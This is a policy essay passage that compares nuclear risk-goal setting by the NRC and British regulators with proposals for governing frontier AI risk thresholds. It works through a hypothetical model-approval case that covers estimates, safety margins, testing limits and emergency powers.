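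The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a draft for comment in 1982. One response, *Comments on NUREG-0880*, which is listed under the NRC's name, rejected any attempt by the agency to define acceptable risks. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983 and a final version in 1986. The commissioners did not include the advisory committee's extra weight for large accidents.

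The final goals limit the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living nearby, to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The limit for cancer deaths among the population near a plant is 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. At the rates the NRC used, Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer, so the limits came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 per year. These are stricter than the British maximum, but they are goals, and a plant can miss them without automatically losing its licence. According to a later NRC policy paper, the 1986 statement was not a regulation, although it influenced later ones.

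The NRC thought estimates of an accident's consequences were very uncertain, so the 1982 draft added a guideline that was easier to assess, a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of a large-scale core melt per reactor-year. AI developers' capability thresholds have a similar purpose but, unlike the core-melt guideline, don't include a probability.

The NRC also left sabotage out of the 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Many of the worst AI risks involve people who deliberately misuse a model, so they resemble the sabotage risk that the goals did not cover.

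"The public sets the limit" is a generous description of what happened in either country, since outsiders only commented and appointed officials decided.

### Proposals for AI

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative set. The proposals since then differ mainly in who would have the power to set and enforce the thresholds.

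In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Independent testers would examine the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable.

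The essay leaves open who would define "unacceptable". It compares the system to the FAA, which must certify an aircraft type before airlines can fly it. But it describes only a power to block models, which might not stop one whose test results were inconclusive. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, which is sensible because officials could punish a company by delaying its product. However, stronger legal protection from politicians also makes the agency harder for voters to correct.

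*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that competing private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly.

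Competition might produce better methods, but it might also favour the most lenient body, since developers would choose their own supervisor. Ball includes safeguards against this. The bigger problem for democratic authority is that the private bodies would decide how much care is enough. Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets", governments would instead set the outcomes that licensed private regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them.

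Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input through multistakeholder panels, in which developers, officials, independent researchers and people affected by AI could discuss risk thresholds. Such a panel could notice harms that engineers had missed. But members are usually chosen for their jobs or the groups they represent, so whoever selects the groups largely determines the balance of opinion. A panel with four seats for companies and one for patients would not represent the public the way a random sample can.

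In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Scientists and the public would each have a veto over lifting the prohibition, rather than separate questions to decide.

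The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. One person might count a 60% majority in a poll as strong buy-in, and another might require a referendum. Given how widely AI researchers disagree, the scientific condition alone could keep the prohibition in place for decades. Many of the statement's supporters would probably welcome that, but people should recognise that it is a choice about how cautious to be.

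The 2026 proposal would confine citizens' assemblies to a few tasks. Before a decision, an assembly would set the bounds on emergency action and state what people value and how much risk they will accept. Afterward, it would review whether institutions had acted legitimately. It would not diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and because sharing the details could be dangerous. This role fits what assemblies have shown they can do, although the review would be weak if officials could ignore it.

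The table compares these proposals with the nuclear precedents.

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the limit | Who applies it | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear limits | The operator, with checks by inspectors | The regulator, after public comments and inquiries | Inspectors, through licences | Ministers in specific cases; Parliament |
| US nuclear safety goals | Operators and NRC staff | NRC commissioners, after workshops and comments | NRC staff, as a guide | Congress |
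| Mandatory tests with a blocking power | A government agency or authorised private testers | Left open | The government | Left open, apart from safeguards against favouritism |
| Private governance bodies | Developers and the private body | The private body, under government oversight | The private body | The government; a developer can also stay out |
| Multistakeholder panels | Developers and outside experts | A company or regulator, with the panel's advice | The company or regulator | Whoever convened the panel |
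| Superintelligence statement | Scientists | No numerical limit; both groups must agree | Left open | Scientists or the public, by withholding agreement |
| Assemblies before and after | Experts | The assembly states how much risk people will bear | Officials and experts | The assembly reviews conduct but does not decide cases |

Most of the AI proposals are more specific about testing than about the limit. A law could combine several of them, for example by having an assembly recommend a limit, Congress enact it, and authorised testers examine each model. That would resolve the question in the third column but not the practical difficulties.

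### One release under a divided procedure

Suppose Congress has passed a law under which no AI model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. A technical agency must approve each release, Congress can overrule it, and a citizens' assembly reviews the agency's conduct once a year. A developer now applies to release a model that is unusually good at biology.

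The agency's experts have already influenced the result. They offered the assembly three limits it could recommend: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. People often choose the middle of a list, so a list that began at 1 in 10,000 might have produced a stricter law. The experts also chose what to compare the numbers with, as British officials did when they used traffic deaths. They described only a full release or none, although the developer could have offered the model to verified laboratories first. The 1996 committee's approach would help, because members could have asked for other options and comparisons before the experts finished their analysis.

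Three teams then estimate the risk. Their answers are 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and the agency has no good reason to trust one team more than another. The middle estimate is within the limit, but the average, about 1 in 2,900, is well over it. Whoever chooses between the middle and the average therefore decides whether the model goes on sale. The US nuclear advisers faced this problem in 1980 and applied their limits to the average, which gives high estimates more influence. Congress could specify the average too, but few legislators would realise how much that choice could affect the result.

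Jackson and colleagues suggest handling such uncertainty with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked factors, such as an attacker's skill and the strength of a safeguard, in which the probability of each factor depends on those leading to it. Analysts can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one network and update it as evidence arrives. This would show the three teams exactly where they disagree, but not who is right about a factor that nobody has measured.

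The agency could also require a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice calls for one but that developers often leave it out. With a tenfold margin, the agency would approve only models with an estimated risk below 1 in 100,000, and the middle estimate would fail as well. Here too, a choice that sounds technical would decide whether the model is approved. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform such decisions without determining them. That is reasonable when estimates are this poor, but it returns much of the authority over acceptable risk to the agency.

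The developer objects that its model would also speed up vaccine research and could save more lives than it endangers. Some established methods of risk management allow a new risk if it is offset by equal or larger reductions in risk elsewhere, but the limit Congress wrote does not. The agency could recommend a change in the law, but if it quietly made an exception, it would be deciding on its own authority to risk some lives in order to save others.

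It may also be impossible to show that any model meets the limit. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 years of a model's use without an attack. Fifty similar models would take 600 years to accumulate that much use. The agency must therefore combine estimates of smaller parts of the risk, as nuclear engineers do.

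Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic simulated attacks, each representing one group's whole effort, and none gets past the model's safeguards. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such groups would get help from the model. If ten groups try each year, and a group that gets help has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out an attack, the yearly risk is at most 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. If 50 groups try, the upper bound rises to 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Testing the model can't show how many groups will try. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoided this kind of question by leaving sabotage out of its safety goals.

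If nobody can show that a model meets a risk limit, the limit works as a ban under an approval rule. Under a blocking power, the same limit may not stop any model, because the agency can't show that a model exceeds it either. Congress would have to say what evidence is sufficient as well as what risk is acceptable. For example, it could instruct the agency to treat 20 attempts a year as the standard assumption and to revise the figure in public. The 1983 committee recommended written assumptions for much the same reason.

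Suppose the agency approves a model and, three weeks later, somebody publishes a way around its safeguards. No assembly could meet in time, so the agency needs emergency powers that the public has already agreed to. The law might let it suspend access for 14 days and require a court or a committee of Congress to approve any extension. Experts would diagnose the fault. The limits on these powers should also account for the harm that a suspension causes, since hospitals and laboratories may by then depend on the model. Emergency powers would be of little use once anyone can download the model.

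When the assembly reviews the episode, its members will know how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. If the method led to an attack, members may blame officials for missing a danger that was not obvious. If nothing happened, they may think the suspension was an overreaction. Organisers could give half the members only the evidence officials had at the time and compare the two groups' verdicts.

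Congress might also want to overrule the agency, perhaps because a rival country has released a stronger model. Elected representatives should be able to change the limit, because otherwise the public would have no more control over the agency than over a company. But if they can exempt one model at a time, developers will lobby for exemptions. Congress could reduce this danger by adopting a rule that any change must apply to all models and requires a recorded vote and a published estimate of the added risk. A later Congress could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.
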